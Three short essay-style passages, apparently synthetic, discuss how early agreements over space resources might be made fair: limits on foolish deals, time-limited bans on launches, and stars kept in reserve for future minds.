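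A foolish deal does more harm if nobody can break it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little. To prevent such mistakes, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, and capping what they can commit at, for example, a tenth of their claim on future resources. An impartial judge could also void a deal that was unwise given what people could have known at the time, but not one they only came to regret. If the first voters had reasoned well from what they knew, the judge could not help the second voters, so this power could not replace a vote on new evidence.

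The two proposals are easier to reconcile if different parts of the ban last for different lengths of time. Nobody knows what people should eventually do with the stars, so MacAskill's argument is a good reason to refuse all launches for only perhaps 20 years at a time. Nobody knows who would win a race for the stars either, so rivals can agree on shares that a clear leader would later reject. The first voters could therefore make a rule about fair shares last much longer than the ban on launches. Forethought similarly accepts that early deals might settle who owns resources but leave open how the owners may use them.

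A lasting rule about shares would still bind people who had no part in making it. If existing countries divided all the reachable stars among themselves, a mind created the following year would own none. The countries could instead divide a tenth of the stars and reserve the rest, so that newcomers could help decide what happened to them. But the reserved stars would still be worth racing for unless the superintelligence guarded them as firmly as the shares.
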